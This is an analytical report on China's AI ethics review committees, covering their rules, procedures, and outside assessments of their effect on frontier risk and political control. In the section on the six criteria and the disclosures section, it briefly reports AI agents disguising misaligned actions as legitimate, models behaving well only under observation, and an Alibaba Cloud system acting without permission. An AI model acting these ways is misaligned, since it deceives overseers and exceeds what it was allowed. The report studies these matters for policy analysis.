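# Outside assessments of China's mandatory science and technology ethics review committees in AI companies

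## What the committees are and who has assessed them

Under Chinese regulations, a science and technology ethics review committee is a body that an organisation sets up to review its own research projects before they start and to check on them afterwards. The rules apply to universities, hospitals, research institutes and companies, and cover gene editing and animal experiments as well as artificial intelligence. In an AI company, the committee (the "ethics committee" from here on) can approve a project, send it back for changes or reject it. For projects on a short official list of high-risk research, the government arranges a further review by outside experts.

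A small number of translators and analysts outside the Chinese government have written about the committees, mostly in passing. The open questions are whether the committees hold back dangerous AI, whether they serve the Communist Party's political priorities, and how they compare with ethics boards in the West. Much of the commentary is about Chinese AI regulation as a whole, so its praise or criticism is weak evidence about the committees.

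### The rules and their dates

On 21 March 2022, the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a policy document on ethics in science (the 2022 Opinions). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published an English version, *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*. The 2022 Opinions gave research institutions the main responsibility for ethics review and put the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) in charge of oversight. MOST and nine other bodies, including a committee of the Central Military Commission, then set out the procedure in the trial Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews (the 2023 Measures), which cover all sciences and took effect on 1 December 2023. On 7 August 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) posted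 a draft that applied this system to AI. The final version, the trial measures on AI ethics review and services (the 2026 AI Measures), followed in spring 2026. The 2023 Measures still govern anything the 2026 AI Measures don't cover.

Sources differ by two weeks on the date of the final text. The Chinese original, reprinted in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' bulletin *清风物语* (2026), is dated 20 March 2026 and took effect on issue. *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, a note from SESEC, a European standards project in China, gives the date as 2 April. Xinhua, the state news agency, announced the rules on 3 April in *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). The ministries most likely issued the document in March and publicised it in April. MIIT's website dates the draft 7 August. Later August dates probably reflect press coverage,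 such as MLex's *China moves to sharpen ethical rules for AI research, development* (2025), which appeared on 26 August.

### Does every AI company need a committee?

*China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, says that all companies engaged in AI development must establish an ethics review committee. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, describes the duty in similarly broad terms in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of its newsletter AI Safety in China. It also notes that the 2025 draft asked organisations to set up committees only "where conditions permit", and that the final version dropped the phrase.

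Doing AI research does not by itself oblige an organisation to set up an ethics review committee. Under Article 9 of the 2026 AI Measures, organisations set up committees in accordance with the relevant requirements of Article 4 of the 2023 Measures. In CSET's English translation, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), Article 4 makes a committee compulsory for organisations that work in fields such as life sciences, medicine and AI and "whose research involves sensitive S&T ethics areas". Other organisations that need ethics review may set one up.

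Article 12 of the 2026 AI Measures also suggests that not every company must have its own committee. It directs project leaders whose organisation has no committee to a service centre, an outside body that carries out reviews under government supervision. This provision would be less necessary if every company had to have a committee, but it isn't decisive evidence, because it also helps companies whose committee isn't capable of doing the review.

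It is hard to tell how many AI companies can do without a committee, because the 2023 Measures define "ethical risk" and "minimal risks" but not "sensitive". An official who wanted to apply the requirement broadly could argue that any large chatbot touches on public order or human dignity. A start-up that trains a model to spot cracks in ceramic tiles has a much better case for not needing a committee.

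The duty to obtain a review is also wider than the duty to have a committee. Any AI project in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development needs a review by someone. The introductory note to the draft in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) describes this better than the broader summaries do, because it says organisations must "set up or outsource" their committees.

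### Members and votes

An ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and deputy chairs. Members serve renewable terms of up to five years. The 2023 Measures call for specialists in the relevant science, people with backgrounds such as ethics and law, members of different genders, and members from other organisations. The 2026 AI Measures also require an AI committee to include experts in AI technology and its applications. Neither sets a minimum number of members from outside the organisation or specifies who appoints the members. The company provides staff, office space and money, and must take effective measures to let the committee work independently.

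A quorum is five members, who must come from the different categories of expertise. Approval and refusal both need the votes of two-thirds of those present. That threshold appears only in the 2023 Measures, but it carries over because the AI text has no voting rule of its own. With five present, a decision takes four votes. A three-to-two split therefore results in neither approval nor refusal, and the rules contain no procedure for breaking the deadlock.

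### One project from application to follow-up

Suppose a private company in Hangzhou, with a seven-member committee, wants to build a companion app: a chatbot that remembers what users confide in it, plays the part of a friend or partner, and strongly affects their moods. (A real one would also fall under the separate rules on AI companions that took effect on 15 July 2026.)

The project leader gives the committee a plan, a risk assessment and a written commitment to research ethics. The plan must describe the algorithms, data sources, testing methods and intended users. The risk assessment must cover the ethical risks of the app's expected use and include measures to monitor and contain them. The 2025 draft also required it to cover the risks of misuse and abuse, but the ministries removed those words.

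Once the committee accepts the application, it has 30 days to decide, or longer in complex cases. As few as two members can review a new project under a simplified procedure, but only if its risks are no greater than those of daily life. An app that influences people's emotions shouldn't qualify, so the committee meets. Five members attend and assess the project against six criteria, including human well-being and privacy. They vote four to one in favour, the minimum needed for approval.

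If the committee had wanted changes, the company would have had to return for another review. Geopolitechs translates this option as "approval after modification", but the Chinese, 修改后再审, means "review again after modification". The 2023 Measures include both approval and repeat review after modification, while the AI text includes only repeat review. A company that objects to a decision has three working days to appeal to the same committee.

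The four votes may not be final, because the government organises a second review of any project on the high-risk list. This review is called expert re-examination (CSET translates the term as "expert reconsideration", Concordia AI as "expert review"). The AI list has three entries, all carried over from the seven in the 2023 Measures: human-machine fusion systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; systems able to sway public opinion; and highly autonomous decision-making systems in settings where safety is at stake.

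Treating the companion app as a "fusion system" is an assumption. The rules don't define the phrase, and the ministry's official explainer, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (MIIT, 2026), only repeats it. The phrase might cover only devices worn on or implanted in the body, not chatbots. But officials are clearly concerned about emotional dependence. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), a report on a pilot of the review system in selected provinces, lists it among the growing risks.

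If the app does count, the company applies to the provincial authorities, or to the relevant national ministry if it is a centrally owned state enterprise. Companies can skip this stage if a registration with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), or another official approval, already covers ethics. Otherwise the province assembles at least five experts, none of them from the committee that approved the app. They consider whether the committee's opinion was lawful and its risk assessment reasonable, taking into account the state of China's technological development. Approval requires two-thirds of the whole panel, including absent members, so a panel of five again needs four votes. The province has 30 days to reply, and the committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion. Together the two reviews can take about two months, excluding any extension and the paperwork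 in between.

The company registers the project on a national platform that MOST runs within 30 days of approval, and submits the plan and the results of both reviews. It files a report on the committee's work and on its listed projects by 31 March each year. The committee generally has to check the app again at least every six months, compared with every twelve months for an ordinary project, and it can suspend or end the work. If the risks change greatly, for example because the company adds voices that imitate dead relatives, the project goes through both reviews again.

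A company without a committee would take the same route through a service centre, if one were available. These centres are still being set up. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, was preparing to open one in August 2026, according to MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026). A centre may carry out first reviews and re-examinations, but not both for the same project.

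### The assessors

CSET has mainly contributed translations of the 2022 Opinions, the 2023 Measures and the AI draft, each with an introductory note of a few sentences. The notes are mostly descriptive, but in one sentence of the note on the AI draft, CSET offers its own reading of the committees' task as confirming that technology does not endanger lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". The draft contains no such phrase.

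Concordia AI publishes the newsletter AI Safety in China, along with reports on the same subject. The newsletter's item on the 2026 AI Measures compares the final text with the draft but gives no verdict. It concludes that the effect will depend on details of implementation, many of which CAICT and another institute plan to fill in through standards on risk assessment, committees and reviewers' skills. Concordia AI belongs to the AI safety working group of TC260, one of China's most important bodies for AI standards, so it can follow this process closely but may also have a reason to be tactful.

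The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, published two policy analyses by Matt Sheehan. *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored* (Sheehan, 2022) describes three approaches the Chinese government was starting to take to regulating algorithms. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) covers what the regulations entail and what other countries can learn from them. The first, a commentary, came out in January 2022, before the 2022 Opinions. The second, a paper, came out in July 2023, two months before the ministries finalized the 2023 Measures. Both are better evidence on Chinese AI regulation in general than on committees working under the present rules.

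DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates and discusses Chinese technology policy, has no dedicated judgement on the committees. Its most relevant material covers a model AI law that scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences drafted in 2023. Although the scholars' research group had AI ethics review in its name, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) devotes only one article, a single sentence, to the subject. Article 40 requires developers and providers to carry out reviews under existing national rules. The draft also makes an ethics review system one of the conditions for a permit to develop high-risk AI. Of the five commentators in DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law*, only Jason Zhou of Concordia AI mentioned MOST's ethics reviews, and he complained that the draft left their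 relationship to the new permits unclear. AI Safety in China later reported that version 3.0 of the model law, from March 2025, would require public-sector bodies that work with AI to set up ethics review mechanisms. None of these versions is an official bill.

These sources come from a small, connected group. Concordia AI organised the translation that DigiChina published, and Ben Murphy, who manages CSET's translations, contributed to it. Agreement among them shouldn't count as fully independent confirmation.

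Geopolitechs, which provides an unofficial English text of the 2026 AI Measures, offers the boldest commentary. It calls the procedure a "quasi-administrative approval process" and compares the continuing checks to those on medicines and medical research. It is one of the few sources to judge the committee system itself, but it bases that judgement on the wording of the rules rather than on any committee's record.

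Readers who don't know Chinese have also had to work with old texts. CSET translated an early draft of the 2023 Measures, but its English version of the final text is dated 3 April 2025, almost 18 months after publication. Its translation of the draft AI rules is dated 12 May 2026, nine months after the draft came out and more than seven weeks after the final rules took effect. CSET said then that it was translating the final text, but it does not appear to have published that translation by early December 2026. Readers who rely on CSET for the AI rules therefore have only the draft, which still limits the duty to set up a committee to organisations with "the necessary prerequisites" and asks applicants about misuse.

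## Whether the committees restrain AI risk

Frontier AI risk is the risk of severe harm from the most capable models, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, or loss of human control. Concordia AI and Geopolitechs have expressed some hope that the ethics committees could improve AI safety, while Carnegie has been more doubtful. All three based their judgments on the wording of rules and policies rather than on any committee's decisions.

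### The hopeful view

Companies need ethics review before research begins, so it applies earlier than most Chinese AI regulation. In *AI Safety in China #4*, published in late 2023 just after the ministries finalised the 2023 Measures, Concordia AI described this as unusual and thought the system might become an important tool for AI safety. The rules were detailed, which would make them easier to enforce, and one entry on the high-risk list, highly autonomous decision-making systems, could cover a broad range of AI. But Concordia AI thought the system's significance would depend on how strictly officials enforced it.

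Concordia AI was no more definite about the new AI rules in April 2026. That may not be its latest view, since the archive of its *AI Safety in China* lists a longer report, *State of AI Safety in China (2026)*, published on 14 July.

Geopolitechs is more confident. It likens the procedure to official approval and writes that China puts more weight on controllability and risk prevention than the OECD's AI principles or the EU's AI Act do. The comparison with official approval goes too far because, unlike a medicines regulator, an AI company's ethics committee is part of the company it reviews and is funded by it. The committee also makes the final decision, even after a government re-examination.

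Geopolitechs also writes that companies must submit proof of ethics review at filing, when they register an algorithm with the CAC, but no article in the text it translates contains this requirement. Such a requirement would matter a great deal, because a company that skipped the review might be unable to launch its product. The text does require registration, but on MOST's platform rather than with the CAC. Article 26 connects ethics review with filing by letting a filing excuse a company from expert re-examination. Geopolitechs may have had the CAC's own rules or practice in mind. Sheehan found references to company ethics committees in the CAC's three-year plan for governing algorithms, but these don't establish that ethics review is a condition of filing.

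### The sceptical view

Sheehan's January 2022 commentary for Carnegie is also the main source of scepticism. He described MOST's approach as the lightest of three that Chinese government bodies were then taking to AI. The CAC was writing rules for algorithms and CAICT was building tests and certificates, while MOST published ethical principles and relied on companies and researchers to supervise themselves. Sheehan thought this fit poorly with China's increasingly hands-on regulation of technology, and that the mismatch could weaken MOST's efforts. But he expected many practical questions about trustworthy AI to come up first in companies' ethics committees.

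All of this predates the mandate. In 2022 MOST was encouraging companies to set up committees. Since December 2023, companies that do ethically sensitive research have been required to have them, and the government re-examines high-risk projects. MIIT, which Sheehan called powerful, is now in charge of AI ethics governance. The complaint that the system is voluntary is therefore out of date, but the complaint that companies supervise themselves still applies to every project outside the high-risk list, because no outside body has to review the committee's decision before work starts.

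In June 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that China was promoting AI as an engine of growth but had also begun "to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks from frontier AI". That October, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) examined a non-binding national framework for grading AI risks, which could preview future standards and perhaps regulations. Both pieces make it harder to argue that Beijing ignores frontier risk, but they assess Chinese AI policy as a whole and don't show whether a company's own committee would stop a dangerous project.

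### Would the six criteria catch a dangerous model?

Article 15 of the 2026 AI Measures gives committees six criteria. The table applies them to a model that helps a user make a biological weapon and to one that escapes its developer's control. The last two columns are interpretation, since the article mentions neither case.

| Criterion | What the committee considers | Help with weapons | Escape from control |
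|---|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | Scientific and social value; balance of risks and benefits | Possibly, if the committee counts misuse as a risk | Possibly |
| Fairness and justice | Training data, bias, discrimination, algorithmic exploitation | No | No |
| Controllability and trustworthiness | Robustness in extreme situations; users' ability to intervene; monitoring and emergency plans | In part, if robustness includes resistance to users who try to get round safeguards | The best chance of the six |
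| Transparency and explainability | Disclosure of purpose, logic and potential risks; technical means of explanation | Indirectly | Indirectly |
| Accountability and traceability | Logs at each stage; staff qualifications | Only after the event | Only after the event |
| Privacy | Protection of personal data | No | No |

Controllability is the review criterion that comes closest to addressing AI risk, but it suits loss of control better than weapons. The committee considers whether users can control, guide and intervene in the model's basic operation. A model that gives weapons advice on request passes easily because it does what the user wants. For a model that might escape, the criterion is relevant but shallow, because an off switch that works in normal use is little protection against a model that behaves well only while someone is watching. A committee can't detect such deception from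 a project plan. Chinese researchers know about this problem. AI Safety in China summarised work by a Fudan University team, which found in simulated tests that stronger AI agents disguised misaligned actions as legitimate behaviour.

A committee would have to consider help with weapons under human well-being, where it weighs risks against benefits. Suppose a company wants to train a large model on biology papers so that it can design drugs. The same model might be able to help a novice grow a dangerous virus. A careful committee could raise this and refuse approval. But the company's risk assessment only has to cover the expected use, which is drug design, and the ministries cut the draft's reference to misuse. Even if a member asked about viruses, the rules don't specify a test the company must run or a result that would require the committee to refuse.

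The gap extends beyond ethics review. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded nine AI companies and found that no binding national regulation or standard in China explicitly addressed frontier AI risks or set out how to assess them.

Early review, which Concordia AI found promising, has the drawback that the committee can assess only a plan, and developers often can't tell what a large model will be able to do until they have trained it. Much therefore depends on the follow-up. The project leader must report changes in risk promptly, and the committee can suspend the work, but its own checks can be twelve months apart, which is a long time at the present pace of AI development. In August 2026, Concordia AI reported that its indices of frontier risk had risen severalfold, with multiple models crossing a key threshold.

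China's leaders talk publicly about AI risk. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for countries to keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control". His speech is the first in the collection of Chinese statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation. The memo does not include the ethics committees among its promising signals.

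Priorities look different at lower levels. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the risk unlikely in the near term. According to Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*, Wei Yiming, who chairs the expert committee on ethics for the sector that MIIT regulates, responded to the new AI rules by calling for work on explainable AI, fairness monitoring and deepfake detection. These aims are sensible and match Article 15 well, but they would do little about a model that can design a pathogen.

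### Three weak points in the procedure

Expert re-examination brings in people from outside the company, so much depends on which projects reach it. The 2026 AI Measures don't specify who decides whether a project is on the high-risk list. Under Article 22, the organisation applies for re-examination after its committee has approved the project, so in practice the company and its committee decide first. Phrases like "highly autonomous" give them wide discretion. The maker of a coding agent for power stations could argue that the agent isn't highly autonomous because an engineer signs off every change. If the committee agreed, the province would receive no application, and the company wouldn't have to register the project, because project registration covers only the high-risk list. Officials might still hear of it from a whistleblower, since Article 31 requires channels for reporting violations.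 MIIT and MOST can also change the list as needed, and could close much of this gap without a new law by adding the most capable general-purpose models.

A project on the list can skip re-examination by the expert panel if it goes through filing and the filing already covers ethics, though the company's own committee must still review it. Large public chatbots are obvious candidates for this exemption because they are on the list for their ability to sway public opinion and go through filing as generative AI services. The exemption is a concern because filing does not appear to test for frontier risk. When Concordia AI examined a draft standard for the accompanying security reviews in 2023, it found that the standard covered content control, discrimination and privacy instead. The committees matter most for models that a company trains for internal use and never offers to the public, because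 these models don't need filing and the committee may be the only body that reviews them.

Penalties are the other problem. The 2026 AI Measures set no fines of their own. Article 32 refers violations to other laws and names four: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress. Chinese penalties for AI service providers can be heavy, and the Future of Life Institute cites fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover, as well as suspension of the service. But it is doubtful whether these penalties would cover a failure to hold an ethics review. If a company began a dangerous project without review, but leaked no data and left no network insecure, officials might struggle to find a breach of the first three laws. The Cybersecurity Law gained an article on AI in October 2025 that mentions ethics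 guidelines, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* pointed out that the article belongs to a chapter on support and promotion, which outlines general actions by the state. The article therefore creates no obvious offence for a company.

### What companies disclose

Zhou Jingren, a senior AI executive at Alibaba, said that the company had set up an ethics committee for large language models from the outset and had invited experts from different fields (World Internet Conference, 2026). The World Internet Conference is a Beijing-based organisation that Alibaba helped to found. Zhou's remark is evidence that the committee exists, but it does not show that the committee has ever stopped anything.

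The conference's AI committee later visited Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu and three security companies, and reported that they had risk controls from training to deployment. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Mobilizes Tech Champions to Standardize State-Managed Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) presented the visits as a sweeping state inspection. That seems overblown because the organisation was visiting its own members, which also means the favourable findings aren't strong evidence.

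The best evidence that the committees restrain AI risk would be a project that a committee refused or suspended, or a company that the government punished for skipping review. Neither Concordia AI nor Geopolitechs cites such a case in its commentary on the rules. The lack of examples proves little, because the 2026 AI Measures have companies report to the government and don't require anyone to publish decisions. Outsiders would therefore struggle to tell a committee that stopped several bad projects from one that approved everything.

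The AI Safety Index covers internal governance more broadly. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave DeepSeek and Z.ai an F for governance and accountability, and Alibaba Cloud a D-. The category covers a company's legal structure and whistleblower arrangements, so these aren't grades for ethics committees. The panel also worked mainly from public documents, so a low grade can mean bad governance or just secrecy. None of the three companies had published a safety framework, and the Index recommended that each publish one, along with its governance structure. Only Z.ai answered the Institute's survey. It described a "Safety Center" with at least ten technical staff working on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). The Institute also warns that Chinese companies may make few voluntary safety commitments partly because their regulators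 have different expectations.

In one incident in the Index, an Alibaba Cloud AI system acted without permission, which is close to what a controllability review should catch. The panel credited the company with handling the incident properly. It is unclear whether the ethics committee had reviewed the project or helped with the response.

Some Chinese developers seem to be holding their models back. Headlines from Concordia AI in September and October 2026 mention a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, curbs on cyber offence at Kimi, and a new safety department at ByteDance. The ethics committees may have had no part in these measures. A safety team can delay a release or block a type of request without an ethics review, and the headlines don't show who made the decisions.

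### Standards and bodies on the way

Standards could supply some of what Article 15 lacks. AI Safety in China reported that CAICT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) are planning standards, including for service centres and review procedures. Companies would probably take even voluntary standards seriously because, as the Future of Life Institute explains, Chinese regulators refer to them when judging whether a company has complied with binding rules. A risk-assessment standard that included a test of whether an AI system helps with weapons would give a committee something specific to demand.

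Such a test looked unlikely a few years ago. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found that industry associations' AI safety work focused on content and data security. Standards writers have since taken more interest in frontier risk. At the first meeting of a new AI safety working group in March 2026, its chair, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Wei Kai, one of the vice-chairs, comes from CAICT, so the institute could carry ideas from that group into ethics review. But the two are separate lines of work, and CAICT could easily write an ethics standard about bias and privacy and leave frontier risk to others.

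MLex reported that CAICT's planned service centre would advise companies as well as review their projects. An outside reviewer with full-time staff could be stricter than a committee of colleagues, but it could also be more lenient, because the rules allow a centre to train and advise a company and then review its project. In 2022, Sheehan raised a related concern about CAICT's certificates for facial recognition systems. He thought they could speed up progress on making algorithms interpretable or turn into "bureaucratic rent seeking", depending on their technical rigour.

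The newest body is an academic society for science and technology ethics, which China founded at Fudan University in Shanghai on 27 November 2026, as the 2022 Opinions had called for. The national society's first president, Mei Hong, said it would work on ethics norms and standards, give professional advice and promote training, according to Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026). He did not mention any power to review projects or supervise committees.

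## Whether the reviews serve the party-state's political priorities

An ethics committee could serve the Communist Party by blocking AI that threatens the Party's authority, or by approving whatever the state wants built. CSET suggests the first in its note on the 2025 draft, and the rules give this reading some support, though less than CSET's wording implies. The second is closer to a warning that MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, gave in its 2021 report *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, before companies had to have committees. This second reading is harder to dismiss, but also harder to test.

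### Party language and political incentives

The 2022 Opinions contain the most explicit party language. In CSET's translation, they take Xi Jinping Thought as their guide and call for stronger "centralized and unified leadership" by the Party over science and technology. Party members who break the ethics rules face Party discipline as well as ordinary penalties. If a project is controversial because of "differences in public perception", the organisation behind it should "guide the public to view such matters scientifically", a phrase that makes some ethical objections sound like ignorance.

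Most of this establishes who is in charge and gives a committee little to check. The five ethical principles in the same document are human well-being, the right to life, fairness, risk control and openness. The first uses the Party slogan of "people-centered" development, but none requires researchers to protect the Party. The 2023 Measures and the 2026 AI Measures both cite the 2022 Opinions as a basis but don't repeat the passage on Xi Jinping Thought.

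MERICS was more concerned that AI companies had political, financial and reputational reasons to build what the security services wanted, regardless of their ethics codes. The government supported these companies and was often a major customer. The facial recognition company Megvii had an AI ethics committee that was supposed to make recommendations to its board. But one foreign expert listed as a member said he had never joined, and MERICS found it unclear whether the committee had changed anything. MERICS also named Megvii among the companies associated with software for tracking ethnic minorities.

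MERICS found genuine concern about AI ethics among Chinese researchers and the public, and described a man who sued a Hangzhou wildlife park over its facial recognition gates and won. But it worried that political goals would prevail where they conflicted with ethical concerns.

The rules have changed since then, probably more than the incentives. A company must now register its committee's members with the government, so listing someone who never joined would be riskier. A product that picks out Uyghur faces should fail the fairness criterion, which covers discrimination. But the company still pays for the committee, and a police force can still be a valuable customer. A committee that turned down a police contract on ethical grounds would be evidence against MERICS's prediction, but none of the outside assessments describes such a case.

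### What CSET's reading rests on

CSET's note says the committees must protect human lives and the "Communist Party-led social order." The draft's references to human health and the right to life match the first claim, but nothing in the draft directly matches the second. Apart from the translator's footnotes, the Party appears only in Article 22, in a phrase for institutions that answer directly to central Party and state bodies.

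CSET's sentence could be based on three passages. Article 2 lists "public order" among the areas where AI may pose ethical risks, Article 3 requires compliance with the Constitution, and the high-risk list includes systems that can mobilise public opinion. The final text, as reprinted by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, keeps the references to public order and the Constitution.

On its own, the phrase "public order" is weak evidence that the reviews serve the party-state's political priorities. The draft lists it between the ecological environment and sustainable development, and the 2023 Measures apply the same phrase to every science. It would naturally cover a system that sends out fake earthquake warnings or jams a city's traffic lights. Chinese officials can interpret it more broadly. The criminal law's section on public order includes "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a charge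 that the authorities often use against government critics. But the phrase does not itself instruct committees to check for threats to Party rule.

The reference to the Constitution gives CSET stronger support. Since 2018, the Constitution's first article has described Party leadership as the defining feature of Chinese socialism, so a duty to obey the Constitution is, on paper, a duty to accept Party rule. But the duty is boilerplate and, in CSET's translation of the 2023 Measures, applies equally to AI work and experiments on laboratory mice.

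CSET's other notes also make the sentence look more like an editor's interpretation than a finding. Its notes on the 2022 Opinions, which have far more party language, and on the 2023 Measures both describe the ethics system without mentioning the Party's political aims. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China describes the AI committees simply as bodies that "review projects before they proceed". CSET's sentence is a reasonable guess about how the Chinese state would interpret social order, but it is too strong as a summary of the committees' duties under the draft.

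### "Manipulate", "mobilize" or "influence"?

The entry on public opinion is better evidence of a political purpose, but how strong it is depends on the translation. Cisema, a consultancy, translates it stiffly and almost literally. An app might collect tenants' complaints about a property developer, check them against their contracts and help the tenants organise a protest, all while telling them only true things. The last column of the table is interpretation.

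| Source | Wording | Would the tenants' app be on the list? |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, note on the 2023 Measures | "manipulate public opinion" | Probably not, since it deceives nobody |
| CSET, translation of the 2025 draft | "mobilize public opinion or channel social consciousness" | Yes |
| Geopolitechs, translation of the 2026 AI Measures | "influence public opinion, social mobilization, and social consciousness" | Probably, and a popular news app might be too |
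| Cisema, summary of the 2026 list | "public-opinion mobilization capability or social-awareness guidance capability" | Yes |

"Manipulate" makes the entry sound like a rule against deception, which most people would support. With "mobilize", the concern is the power to move large numbers of people, even if the system deceives no one. CSET's translation therefore supports a more political reading than the word in its note does. "Influence" is broad enough to cover almost any successful media product.

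MERICS pointed out that China's 2017 AI development plan called for strengthening "public opinion guidance". The high-risk list thus treats companies' power to guide public opinion as dangerous, while the government wants more of that power for itself. This fits the Party's aim of ideological security, which means protecting its political authority and official values from challenge.

Other governments also worry about AI that sways the public. The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative techniques and treats systems intended to influence elections as high-risk. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, cites the AI safety strategist Benjamin Hilton, who counts among AI's catastrophic risks the possibility that authoritarian regimes could use it to "manipulate information flows and carefully shape public opinion". The Chinese entry has no exception for state propaganda, so on paper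 a contractor building such a system for a propaganda office would need expert re-examination. But the government organises the re-examination, so it is a poor safeguard against the danger Hilton describes.

### Filing already tests political content

The Chinese government has a more direct way to control what chatbots say. Before launching a public generative AI service that could affect public opinion or mobilise people, a company must file it with the CAC. Concordia AI compares the process to licensing because the company tests its model against a bank of questions, regulators get access before launch, and both provincial and national authorities must approve.

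The China Media Project examined the standard behind these tests, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard covers 31 main risks and requires companies to keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions and update it at least monthly. The questions must cover every type of content the service generates and every language it supports. Some of the risks would be familiar abroad, but violations of "core socialist values", including undermining national unity and endangering national security, come first.

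One set of sample questions, produced partly by a body that helped draft the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible extremism. When the China Media Project asked three Chinese models in English about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, the Zhipu and DeepSeek models named none and praised the government's work to preserve minority cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some programmes but also promoted government initiatives.

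The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) found similar behaviour in Moonshot's Kimi K3, which avoided evaluating Xi Jinping or explaining what happened on 4 June 1989 but gave a detailed assessment of Donald Trump. Such refusals don't prove that a regulator demanded them. HRIC also cites a study by Meta's Oversight Board in which ten leading models, some from outside China, refused 34 percent of requests for political criticism involving restrictive countries, against 14 percent for more permissive ones. The Chinese standard is stronger evidence because its political requirement is explicit.

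By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that use models already on file had completed a simpler local registration. Concordia AI had counted 302 registered systems at the end of 2024.

Several pieces of evidence weaken the case that ethics review is mainly political. Chinese regulators write down the requirement when they want a company to enforce official values, but the six criteria for ethics review do not include it. The pilot notice that Xinhua reported in May 2026 gives algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as examples of ethical risk. According to Geopolitechs, regulators' attention is expanding beyond content to social and labour protection, such as stopping delivery platforms' algorithms from exploiting riders. CAICT,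 the institute that plans to run a service centre, has also helped develop an AI safety benchmark that separates science and technology ethics from content security, as Concordia AI reported.

The exemption for filed services supports the same interpretation, because it can let the CAC's check replace expert re-examination for some of the most politically sensitive products.

Ethics review adds to political control because it also covers internal tools that don't need filing. A marketing company that built a persuasion model for its own staff would have to apply for expert re-examination, so the authorities would know about the model before anyone used it.

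### Safety or security?

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can also confuse English readers because it means both "safety" and "security". It appears in the Chinese terms for "national security" and "cybersecurity", and is also the usual word for "safety" in "AI safety". DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) adds that the word is politically loaded, because the balance between development and *anquan* is one of Xi Jinping's core messages.

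A translator's choice can change how political a document looks. In CSET's translation of the 2022 Opinions, science must not endanger "societal security" or "public security". The second phrase could equally be translated as "public safety", which would suggest laboratory safety more than policing. "Societal security" is harder to put in politically neutral terms. MERICS took the same phrase in China's 2019 AI principles to mean stability and collective well-being as the Party defines them.

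Official translations of *anquan* have also changed. Concordia AI noted that when a major Party meeting in July 2024 called for oversight of AI *anquan*, the official English text used "safety", whereas translations of some earlier documents had used "security". The meeting grouped the issue with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters, so either word could fit.

The ambiguity has led to a disagreement between the China Media Project and two Carnegie researchers. Sheehan argues that Chinese policy documents have begun to include international concerns about frontier AI risk under *anquan*. His colleague Scott Singer saw a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and foreign developers in a safety pledge that Chinese companies signed in December 2024. The China Media Project replies that 10 of the 17 signatories also contributed to the standard that puts core socialist values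 first.

Both sides have a point. Concordia AI reported that in 2024 the standards committee TC260 published a testing document mainly about content, and then a framework that discussed biological misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control. It used the same word for both. But this argument is about Chinese AI regulation in general, and we can conclude little from it about the ethics committees.

Whether *anquan* is translated as "safety" or "security" matters less for the committees than it first seems, because the word does not occur in any of the six criteria in the Chinese text of the 2026 AI Measures. It appears in the opening statement of purpose, in a principle about privacy, in the titles of laws such as the Cybersecurity Law, and in the high-risk entry on autonomous decision-making, where CSET and Geopolitechs both translate it as "safety". "Security" would make that entry seem to be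 about policing, when a driverless car is a more natural example.

### What this means for a reviewer

None of the outside assessments describes what committee members discuss, so how members weigh politics against safety can only be inferred from the rules. Often they wouldn't have to choose between the two. Training a model to resist jailbreaks makes it harder to extract both bomb-making instructions and banned political content. Censors and many AI safety researchers would both welcome a committee's refusal to approve a tool for running thousands of fake social media accounts. Detailed logs help engineers trace a dangerous failure, but could also help the police identify users who asked about a protest.

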